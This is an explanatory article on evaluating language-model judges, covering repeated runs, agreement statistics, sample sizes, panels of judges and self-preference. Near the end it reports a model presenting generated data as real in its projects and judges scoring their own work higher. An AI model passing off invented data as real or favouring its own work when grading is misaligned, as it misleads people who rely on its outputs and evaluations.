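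*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a single run gives the wrong outcome in about 14 of 100 comparisons between two answers, and that a vote of 11 runs does so in about 5. These figures reflect only consistency, so they probably leave out mistakes that a judge makes every time.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores, partly because its criteria are yes/no. If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. This is a good reason to use the median if somebody needs a verdict on that criterion. For a total built from many criteria, the mean is useful because it records the disagreement.

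A majority isn't always the right threshold. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to check its products' replies for faults, such as factual errors or ignoring a student's distress. The judges raised so many false alarms that analysts were wasting time on them. A second model re-examined 140,000 reported failures and confirmed only 6% of them.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's solution. For most of its 21 evaluators, each looking for one kind of fault, the same judge can now check a reply three to five times, and the reply fails only if every verdict is a fail. The program stops at the first pass, so most replies still need only about one request. Replies with mixed verdicts go into a separate record with lower priority.

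If false alarms were independent, this rule would almost eliminate them. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of good replies would do so three times in a row for only 0.0008% of them. In practice, when the company switched three of its evaluators from one run to three, without changing their rubrics, the number of flags fell by only about 40%, because most of the flags came back on every run.

The complete overhaul did far more, cutting false alarms by 99% on 2,482 test cases and total flags from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed faults rose from 24 to 43. But the company had also changed some judge models and rewritten most of the rubrics to fail only clear and serious faults. Five evaluators use only one run, including the one for reading level, whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics contributed most. They also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482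 cases, so the improvement on new material may be smaller.

Requiring every run to agree makes real faults easier to miss. A judge that spots a fault in 90% of runs will flag it in three runs out of three only 73% of the time, and in five out of five only 59%. The new evaluators caught all 570 invented examples of severe faults, but the researchers had deliberately made these faults obvious. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rule suitable for deciding what analysts should read, but not for moderating conversations as they happen.

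### A new grade or a new document

"Three runs" can mean that a judge graded one document three times, which measures how much the judge varies, or that an AI system wrote three documents, which mostly measures how much the system's writing varies.

In the AI Productivity Index, a benchmark run by the company Mercor, scores varied much more between a model's responses to the same task than between repeated gradings of the same response. For the first version, Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, collected three responses from each of 23 models to each of 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine. The best and worst of the three responses were on average 11.9 percentage points apart. When the judges regraded one model's responses, they repeated more than 99% of their verdicts on individual criteria, so grading each response three times would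 have cost a lot and changed the scores very little.

Fennelly and colleagues used the median score of the three responses. They rejected the highest score because one lucky response could hide poor performance overall. If scores are normally distributed, an average gap of 11.9 points between the highest and lowest of three scores implies a standard deviation of about 7, so the best of three would on average be about 6 points above the model's true mean.

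The median has a similar weakness here because it can hide bad responses. These are part of the system's performance, not measurement errors, and someone deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know about them. Suppose a system scores 80% on three quarters of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Its true average is 60%, but the median of three attempts averages 67.5%.

Mercor has since changed its method. In *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) announced 400 tasks, eight runs, a simpler grading process and confidence intervals. They explain that more tasks make the evaluation more consistent, but don't give separate reasons for the other changes. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* now lists the mean score over four responses, with an LLM judge instead of the first version's panel of three.

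The original results suggest plausible reasons for these changes. With a standard deviation of 7 points per response, the typical error on a single task is 4.7 points for the median of three responses, 3.5 for the mean of four and 2.5 for the mean of eight. The panel's majority verdicts matched the experts' 89% of the time, only slightly more than the best single judge's 88.4%, and required three times as many gradings. But with one judge, the scores depend more on how severe that judge is. GPT-5's score rose from 64.2% in the first version to 67% in the second, but this isn't evidence that the model improved, because the tasks and grading also changed.

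### Where the median's protection fails

The 0.7% figure at the start is based on three assumptions, each of which can fail: bad runs are rare, they affect documents at random, and the runs don't share an error.

How often runs go badly wrong depends on the judge and the task. The judges in the AI Productivity Index almost always repeated their verdicts, but in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was much less consistent when comparing two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same comparisons at temperature 0 changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, though the overall score moved by only about one point. Many of these changes may be close calls rather than serious errors. But if a fifth of runs went badly wrong, at least two out of three would do so for about 10% of documents.

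Bad runs may also be concentrated in a few difficult documents. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but all the bad runs come from a tenth of the documents, where the judge misreads a confusing table half the time. At least two of three runs will then go wrong for half of those documents, or 5% of the whole set, so the median gives no better protection than a single run. MagicSchool's recurring flags suggest that such clustering is common.

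Taking the median of repeated runs assumes that the runs don't share an error, which is false when the judge is biased. A harsh judge is harsh in every run, so the median is also too low. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) found this when GPT-4o-mini graded students' analyses of music. One prompting method made the model too harsh and another made it too lenient. The median corrected neither bias, and it added little precision because the runs were already similar.

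Taking the mean, median or majority vote of repeated scores doesn't remove an error that every run shares. The pass rate on MagicSchool's factual-accuracy check once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model. The products had not become less accurate, but combining several runs of the new judge by any of these rules would probably have shown much the same fall.

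## Statistics of agreement and what each one misses

To find an error that all of a judge's runs share, researchers have to compare its scores with scores from another source, usually a human rater. Different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same comparison. Suppose a rater and a judge score five plans from 0 to 20:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Plan E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
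| Rater | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10.4 |
| Judge | 13 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 15.4 |

The judge ranks the plans exactly as the rater does, but scores every one 5 points higher.

### How far apart the scores are

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the simplest measure, exact agreement:

exact agreement = documents with the same score from both graders ÷ all documents

Within-one agreement counts scores that are identical or differ by one point. Exact and within-one agreement are both 0% here. Within-one agreement means little on a short scale, because a judge that gives every document a 3 out of 5 will be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

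The mean absolute difference measures the typical size of the gap, and the mean difference, or bias, measures whether the judge is more severe or more lenient than the rater:

mean absolute difference = sum of |judge − rater| ÷ number of documents

mean difference = sum of (judge − rater) ÷ number of documents

The mean difference and the mean absolute difference are both 5 points in the example, but they are not always equal. If a judge scores half the plans 3 points too high and half 3 points too low, the mean difference is 0 and the mean absolute difference is 3. To compare scales of different lengths, Li and colleagues divide the absolute difference by the length of the scale, which gives 25% in the example.

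Limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman made popular, show how far off the judge might be on a single document:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits. In the example, every difference is 5, so both limits are 5, and subtracting 5 points would correct every score.

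Differences between scorers vary more in real data. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) had two instructors and ChatGPT score 930 written answers, each marked out of 15, from three university courses. ChatGPT's mean difference from the instructors' average was only −0.1 points, but the limits of agreement were −4.2 and 4.0, so its score for one student could still differ from their average by about 4 points. The limits between the two instructors were −3.9 and 2.6, so they often disagreed too.

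### Whether the order matches

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

*r* = covariance ÷ (rater's standard deviation × judge's standard deviation)

To find the covariance, we subtract the rater's mean from the rater's score for each document, do the same for the judge, multiply the two differences, and average the products. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only whether the order matches. Both correlations are 1.0 in the example.

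Adding 5 points to every score, or doubling every score, changes neither correlation. The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's audit could therefore have similar correlations with the human scores even though their severity differed by 219 points out of 1,000.

A few unusual documents can have a large effect on Pearson's correlation. Suppose a rater and a judge each score 50 plans, and their scores are unrelated but both sets have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. Adding two blank plans that both score 0 raises Pearson's correlation from 0 to 0.58, but Spearman's only to about 0.11. Blank documents are a useful test of a judge, but researchers should report the results for them separately.

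Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that on yes/no criteria, five common statistics always have the same value: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews coefficient. Reporting several of them therefore gives no more evidence of agreement than reporting one.

### Intraclass correlation: consistency or absolute agreement

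The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in two main versions. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between graders, and the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. Both use three quantities, for *n* documents and *k* graders:

- *D* is *k* times the variance of the documents' average scores.
- *G* is *n* times the variance of the graders' average scores.
- *E* measures what is left after removing the document and grader averages. It is the sum of the squared leftovers divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

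The formulas for the reliability of one grader are:

consistency ICC = (*D* − *E*) ÷ (*D* + (*k* − 1)*E*)

absolute-agreement ICC = (*D* − *E*) ÷ (*D* + (*k* − 1)*E* + (*k* ÷ *n*)(*G* − *E*))

In the example, the plans' averages have a variance of 4.3, so *D* is 8.6. The graders' averages have a variance of 12.5, so *G* is 62.5. *E* is 0 because the judge is always 5 points higher. The consistency ICC is 8.6 ÷ 8.6, or 1.0. The absolute-agreement ICC is 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 0.4 × 62.5), or 0.26.

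Papers usually label these versions ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1), and the difference is easy to miss. Kim and colleagues present ICC(3,1) as a measure of agreement, although a constant difference in severity doesn't affect it. This hardly matters in their study because the mean differences were under a point.

Another version gives the reliability of the average of all the graders' scores. In the example it is 0.41, but this applies to the rater's and the judge's scores averaged together, so it doesn't help someone who plans to use the judge alone.

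An ICC also depends on how much the documents differ in quality. If their quality has a variance of 16 and the grading error has a variance of 4, the ICC is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. If the variance in quality is only 4, the same grading error gives an ICC of 0.50. Correlations and kappa have the same problem, so a judge can look worse in one study than in another only because the documents were more alike.

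### Kappa and the problem of nearly identical scores

Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To get chance agreement, we multiply the share of documents to which the rater gives a score by the share to which the judge gives it, and add up the results for all scores. Suppose a rater and a judge each pass or fail 100 plans:

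| | Both pass | Only the rater passes | Only the judge passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the plans pass | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Nearly all pass | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

When each grader passes 95% of the plans, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. This is slightly more than the observed 90%, so kappa is slightly negative. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa is still informative, because the graders didn't agree on a single failing plan, so there is no evidence that the judge can recognise one. There is also only weak evidence that it can't, because each grader failed only five plans.

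When few documents meet a criterion, raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, 10 of 100 documents meet a criterion. A judge that finds five of them and raises no false alarms has 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.64. If the judge always answers "not met", it still has 90% agreement, but its kappa is 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percentage agreement with kappa for 21 judges that picked the better of two chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their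 agreement figures leave out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Researchers should calculate both figures on the same documents.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose a judge and a rater agree on 70 of 100 yes/no verdicts, and the judge wrongly passes 20 documents and wrongly fails 10. Kappa is 0.40. If the judge wrongly passes 10 and fails 20, kappa is still 0.40, although the judge has gone from lenient to strict. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing all four counts.

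### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa, the usual choice for graded scores, penalises the square of the difference:

weighted kappa = 1 − average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance

To find the chance figure, we pair every rater score with every judge score, whichever documents they belong to. The formula then simplifies to:

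weighted kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ (rater's variance + judge's variance + mean difference²)

In the example, that is 2 × 3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 3.44 + 25), or 0.22. (The variances here divide by *n*, not by *n* − 1.)

The denominator can't be negative, so weighted kappa always has the same sign as the covariance. When scores barely vary, it can therefore be negative even if the raters agree on most plans. Suppose a rater gives nine plans a 4 and one a 5, and the judge does the same but gives the 5 to a different plan. They agree exactly on 80% of the plans and are never more than a point apart, but weighted kappa is −0.11. If the judge had given every plan a 4, weighted kappa would be 0.

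The formula also shows that a low weighted kappa can come from a difference in severity, a poor match in order or a difference in spread. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was 147 points harsher than the human raters and had a weighted kappa of 0.35. Qwen3 32B was only 55 points harsher, but its weighted kappa was 0.24.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

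Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, with missing scores and with different kinds of scale. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses the measure of disagreement, usually the squared difference for numerical scores. The expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn at random from all the scores, regardless of who gave them. In the example, the observed disagreement is 25 and the expected is 21.5, so alpha is 1 − 25 ÷ 21.5, or −0.16. The negative value means that a plan's two scores are, on average, further apart than two scores picked at random from the whole table.

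*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, shows how to use alpha with a rank correlation. Some of its measures had low alphas across three judges, one of them only 0.42. The rank correlations were nearly as low, so differences in the judges' severity could not explain the disagreement. If the correlations had been high, adjusting for severity might have solved the problem.

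### A ceiling and a compressed scale

We can change the judge's scores in two ways while keeping the rater's at 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13. In the ceiling version, the judge is just as lenient but the scale stops at 15, so the judge gives 13, 14, 15, 15 and 15. In the compressed version, the judge stays close to the middle and gives 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11.

| Statistic | 5 points too high | Ceiling at 15 | Compressed |
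|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Within-one agreement | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Mean difference | +5 | +4 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | 5 to 5 | 1.2 to 6.8 | −3.1 to 3.1 |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Kappa | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
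| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.16 | −0.31 | 0.51 |

The ceiling makes the judge less useful, because the three best plans now have the same score. Yet the mean difference and the mean absolute difference both improve, from 5 to 4, because the judge can no longer overscore the best plans by as much. Subtracting a constant won't fix these scores, because the three plans would still be tied. The easiest way to spot a ceiling is to count how many documents get the top score.

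In the compressed scores, the judge gives the weakest plan 2 points too many and the strongest 2 points too few. The mean difference is still 0 and the Pearson correlation is 0.92, which would look excellent in a paper. The problem is visible in the standard deviations, which are 2.1 for the rater and 0.5 for the judge. A study of a training course could miss most of a real improvement with this judge.

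Compression is easy to confuse with regression to the mean. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person scored too low by accident, and any other grader will tend to score those higher.

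To allow for it, Sunkavalli used the English essays, which two raters had scored. He sorted them by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The compression remained on two of the four topics, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the mean difference separately for outputs that its judge rated low, middling or high. The human annotator was more lenient than the judge, and the gap was largest on the outputs the judge rated lowest. Since the study grouped the outputs by the judge's scores, regression to the mean could have caused part of this pattern.

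### "Moderate", "substantial" and "excellent"

Many papers describe their coefficients in words. For kappa, most follow Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Labels such as "substantial" can make agreement sound better than it is. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify scientific computing tasks, checked two judges against people on 80 cases. It reports "substantial" agreement on its two main measures, but in the same sentence describes agreement on one of them as moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 for both judges.

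The same number can also have different labels under different conventions. Kim and colleagues' ICC of 0.76 between ChatGPT and the instructors' average is "good" under Koo and Li's widely used guidelines and "excellent" under Cicchetti's older ones. *RECOM* (2026), which compares automatic measures of answers to Reddit questions, uses another convention, an alpha of 0.80 as the threshold for reliability, and applies it only to agreement between three models.

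No fixed threshold can suit every use, because the same coefficient value can reflect very different errors. A kappa of 0.64 corresponds to 95% agreement in Rao and Callison-Burch's example, which has few positive cases, but to about 82% if both graders pass half the documents. A company choosing the best ten of 200 plans needs the judge to rank the top plans well, while a school needs accurate scores around the pass mark.

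A better standard is the agreement between two raters on the same documents. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful patterns in AI responses, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six annotators, and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average between people, which was 0.80. This comparison is more informative than a label, but the standard is easy to meet if the raters disagree with each other.

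### One rater or an average of several

A judge usually agrees better with the average of several raters than with any one of them, because averaging cancels some of the raters' random errors. If the raters are about equally reliable and use a similar spread of scores, the relationship is:

correlation with the average of *m* raters = average correlation with one rater × √(*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation between raters))

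Kim and colleagues' results fit the formula almost exactly. ChatGPT's total scores correlated at 0.734 with one instructor's scores and 0.774 with the other's, and the two instructors' scores correlated at 0.832. From these figures, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.788 between ChatGPT's scores and the instructors' average. The actual correlation was 0.789.

With less reliable raters, the increase is much larger. Suppose any two raters correlate at 0.5 and the judge correlates at 0.5 with each of them, making it no better or worse than another rater. Its correlation with the average of two raters will be 0.58, and with the average of twelve it will be 0.68. Comparing 0.68 with the 0.5 between raters would make the judge seem better than a person. Li and colleagues' high agreement figures came from comparing the average of twelve students with the average of six models, so they are weak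 evidence of how well one model would agree with one student.

The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' separate criteria. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.72 between ChatGPT and the instructors' average but only 0.58 between the instructors, and averaging the instructors' scores explains part of the difference. For a fair comparison, researchers should compare the judge's agreement with each rater to the raters' agreement with each other.

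An average can also hide a difference of opinion. If half the raters give a plan 3 because it is risky and half give it 5 because it is ambitious, a judge that gives it 4 matches the average but none of the raters' scores. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many documents have more than one reasonable score, and that forcing each rater to choose one and combining the choices into a single correct answer loses this information.

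### How much 50 or 100 documents can show

Human checks of a judge often use 50 to 100 documents, because raters' time is expensive. This table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for samples of that size. The kappa is for a yes/no criterion that half the documents meet. The last two rows use the standard deviation of the differences in Kim and colleagues' study, which was 2.1 points out of 15.

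| Result | 50 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Kappa of 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| Mean difference | ±0.6 points | ±0.4 points |
| Each limit of agreement | ±1.0 points | ±0.7 points |

With 50 documents, the interval for kappa runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The 0.05 difference between the two kappas in *EUDAIMONIA* is well within the uncertainty, because the kappa between annotators is based on only 90 comparisons and could easily be off by 0.14.

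A sample of this size is much better for measuring severity. If a judge scores 3 points too high out of 15, the error will be obvious after 50 documents, and often after 20. Sunkavalli calculated how many essays it would take to detect five changes in severity between versions of a model. Regrading 20 essays would catch four of them at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays to detect.

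Researchers can overstate the size of a sample by counting criteria instead of documents. A judge that checks ten criteria in each of 100 plans gives 1,000 verdicts, but one misreading can affect several verdicts on the same plan. If errors within a plan correlate at 0.3, the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap. In this method, a program draws whole documents at random, with replacement, to build a new sample of the original size. It recalculates the statistic, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

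The bootstrap fails when every verdict is the same. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 right, every sample redrawn from those results is also 100% right, which wrongly suggests there is no uncertainty. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for proportions instead. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

### What a study should report

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that authors rarely explained how they handled ties, invalid answers or refusals to score. Their checklist of 11 practices covers these gaps. A kappa of 0.7 means something different if the judge skipped 40% of the documents than if it skipped 5%. Overall kappa also depends on how the criteria are combined. In one of their examples, an easy criterion that documents often meet has a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rarely met one has a kappa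 of 0.2. Pooling the verdicts gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

Other proposals from 2026 add tests of the judge's behaviour. Norman and colleagues ask for at least three repeated runs, two different benchmarks, and a check of whether verdicts depend on the order of the answers. One of their judges, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly repeatable but strongly favoured answers in one position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang and two co-authors, 2026) also asks for results on separate parts of the data, estimates of whether judges make the same errors, and a record of the procedure.

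Usami and colleagues propose a datasheet for judges that compare two answers, like the specifications of a measuring instrument. It reports how often a judge picks a winner when both answers are empty or identical, which Llama-3.1-8B did 67% of the time, and how well the judge detects known differences in quality. When Usami and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-32B to declare ties more readily, it stopped preferring one of two equally good answers, but the rate at which it identified an answer with one extra required item fell from 94% to 50%. For judges that score single documents, a similar test would use a blank document, a reworded copy, and a copy with one important part removed.

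For a study that uses a judge to score memos or plans, a reasonable minimum is:

- **The comparison:** the number of documents and raters, how the researchers chose the documents, how many scores are missing, and whether each score is a single one, a median or an average.
- **Both sets of scores:** the mean, the standard deviation and the share of documents with the top score, for the judge and for the raters.
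- **Differences:** the mean difference and the limits of agreement, in points.
- **Order:** Spearman's correlation.
- **Overall agreement:** either the absolute-agreement ICC or quadratic-weighted kappa, with the exact version named.
- **A human benchmark:** the same statistics between individual raters.
- **Yes/no criteria:** kappa and the four counts of agreements and errors for each criterion.
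- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval for every statistic, based on documents and not on separate verdicts.

If the study uses human scores to correct the judge's results, the intervals for the corrected results should also include the uncertainty from the human sample, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends. Researchers should also publish the paired scores where privacy allows, even without the documents, so that readers can calculate any statistic the paper left out.

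## Agreement between different models

Researchers can use the same statistics to compare one judge with another instead of with a rater. A second judge costs far less than a rater, and the results often look reassuring. In the Gap experiment, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o correlated at 0.92. The argument that such agreement supports the scores has three premises:

- The judges make their errors independently, so they rarely arrive at the same wrong score.
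- The judges apply the same standard, so a 4 from one means the same as a 4 from another.
- That standard is the one the researcher intended.

If all three are true, judges that agree are probably right. But judges also agree more often when they make the same errors, and even perfect agreement can reflect a standard that nobody intended.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel is a group of two or more different judges. If its *m* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at *r*, the panel's effective size is:

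effective size = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. With *r* at 0.6, five judges count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. A panel of any size counts as at most 1 ÷ *r* judges, about 1.7 here.

Recent estimates of *r* come from tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two AI replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops.

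| Study | Judges | *r* | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent judges would provide. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The unanimous answers were 91% accurate, compared with 72% for the majority vote across all items. But if nine judges of this ability made errors independently, a unanimous answer would almost never be wrong.

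Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs of replies. On one type of question, a test that treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations found a significant difference between the replies in 79% of samples. A test that counted each pair once found a significant difference in 52%. Researchers should therefore combine a panel's scores for each document before testing for significance, so that each document counts once.

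Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If several judges err independently on 5% of items and the key is wrong on 4%, each judge will appear to be about 91% accurate. Nearly all of them will be marked wrong on the items with a wrong key, so their errors will appear to correlate at 0.40. This matters most for accurate judges like GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which matched the key on 91–93% of pairs. Errors in human scores can have the same effect. If a rater's random errors are as large as the judges', the judges' differences from that rater will correlate at 0.5 even when their own errors are unrelated.

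A panel with a large effective size can still be inaccurate. On one set of 400 pairs, five small models had an effective size of 2.8, twice that of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the other panel. The formula also doesn't account for severity that all the judges share.

### Wrong in the same places

Graded criteria show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch, who found judges to be "wrong in the same places", compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They selected Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies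 did so in 95% of verdicts.

On all seven datasets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Average weighted kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and labels. A researcher who used agreement between judges to estimate agreement with the human labels would have overestimated it each time.

"Wrong" here means different from the raters' rounded average. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters themselves disagreed, so some of those items may have had no clear answer. The judges may also have applied a different standard from the raters. On essays by English learners, the raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that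 weren't in the judges' rubric. Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the labels on these essays 51.0% of the time, almost as often as one rater matched the average of the others (51.4%). A model could therefore come close to the raters' standard, even though the other four judges had agreed on a harsher one.

### Seven judges and the same projects

Judges can agree on which documents are better while applying very different standards. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which seven models wrote data science projects and graded one another's work. For each project, a model chose a question, found data, analysed them with code and wrote a short paper. The judges received the files, a report on whether the code ran, and a rubric with 26 criteria. Some breaches, such as presenting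 invented data as real, reduced the whole score to 0.

Six of the judges ranked the projects similarly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between their scores, but Claude Haiku 4.5 graded erratically. The judges' average scores for the same projects still ranged from 55% to 78%. For a typical writer's first submissions, the most generous judge's average was 28 percentage points above the harshest judge's. When one judge graded the same first submission three times, its highest and lowest scores were only about 6 points apart, so chance explains little of the difference between judges. *MÖVE* found the same on German public-sector tasks, where scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge.

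### Does a judge favour its own work?

Alexander also found that models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other six judges did. The gap was +37 points for Haiku 4.5 and +23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but −3 for GPT-6 Sol and −7 for Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku and Gemini were also among the most lenient judges overall, and GPT-6 Sol and Opus were the two strictest, so general leniency can explain much of the difference between models.

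A constant difference in leniency would cancel out in the 9-point average, because a lenient judge raises the gap for its own work and lowers the gaps for everyone else's. But it doesn't cancel if a judge is lenient mainly on weak work and also writes weak work. Suppose model A writes a weak project and model B a strong one:

| | A's project | B's project |
|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 80 | 90 |
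| Score from B | 60 | 90 |

If model A gives its own project 80 and model B gives it 60, while both give B's project the same score, the models score their own work 10 points higher on average than the other model does. This would be true even if A gave 80 to any equally weak project. To test for self-preference, researchers need to compare A's score for its own project with its scores for equally weak projects by others.

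Something like this probably happened with Haiku 4.5. It gave its own first submissions 54% on average, while Opus gave them 2% and GPT-6 Sol gave them 0%. Most of these submissions contained generated data that Haiku had presented as real. A judge that misses invented data will overscore any project that contains it, and Haiku wrote most of those projects. Brand loyalty is a less likely explanation, at least for Gemini, because 17 of its 21 final projects named Anthropic in their statements on AI use and none named Google.

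Lin found that models did not favour their own work when they graded with a detailed rubric, usually with an official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna gave higher marks than Claude Sonnet 5, by 1.3% of full marks on Luna's answers and 2.2% on Sonnet's. If each model had favoured its own answers, the gap would have been larger on Luna's. The experiment used only one model from each company, so it can't rule out such a preference in other models. A study that compares work from several AI systems should still have models from at least two companies score all of it.

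### Why the judge matters more in some studies

Lin found that the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, but in Sunkavalli's audit it explained 16.7%, more than anything except the essays themselves. The main reason for the difference is probably the rubric. Lin's judges mostly compared exam answers with an official answer, while Sunkavalli's applied general criteria for good writing, so what earned 160 points rather than 120 depended on the model.

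*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested judges on several tasks. The choice of judge explained 0.6% of the variance for translations, where the judges had a reference text, and 43.8% for summaries. It explained 22.2% on mathematics, so judges can disagree even when a question has a right answer. One reason for the disagreement on mathematics is that Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges when the prompt contained no examples.

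Lin also used a narrower range of models than Sunkavalli. This probably explains less of the conflict, because the stronger models that Lin added as a check gave nearly the same scores.

The share of variance explained by the judge, like an ICC, depends on how much the documents differ. In Alexander's experiment, the judges' average scores were up to 23 points out of 100 apart, but the judge explained only 4% of the variance. Sunkavalli's judges were up to 22 points apart and explained four times as much. Alexander's projects varied far more in quality, with average first scores from 7% for Haiku to 92% for Opus, so the differences between judges made up a smaller share of the total variance.

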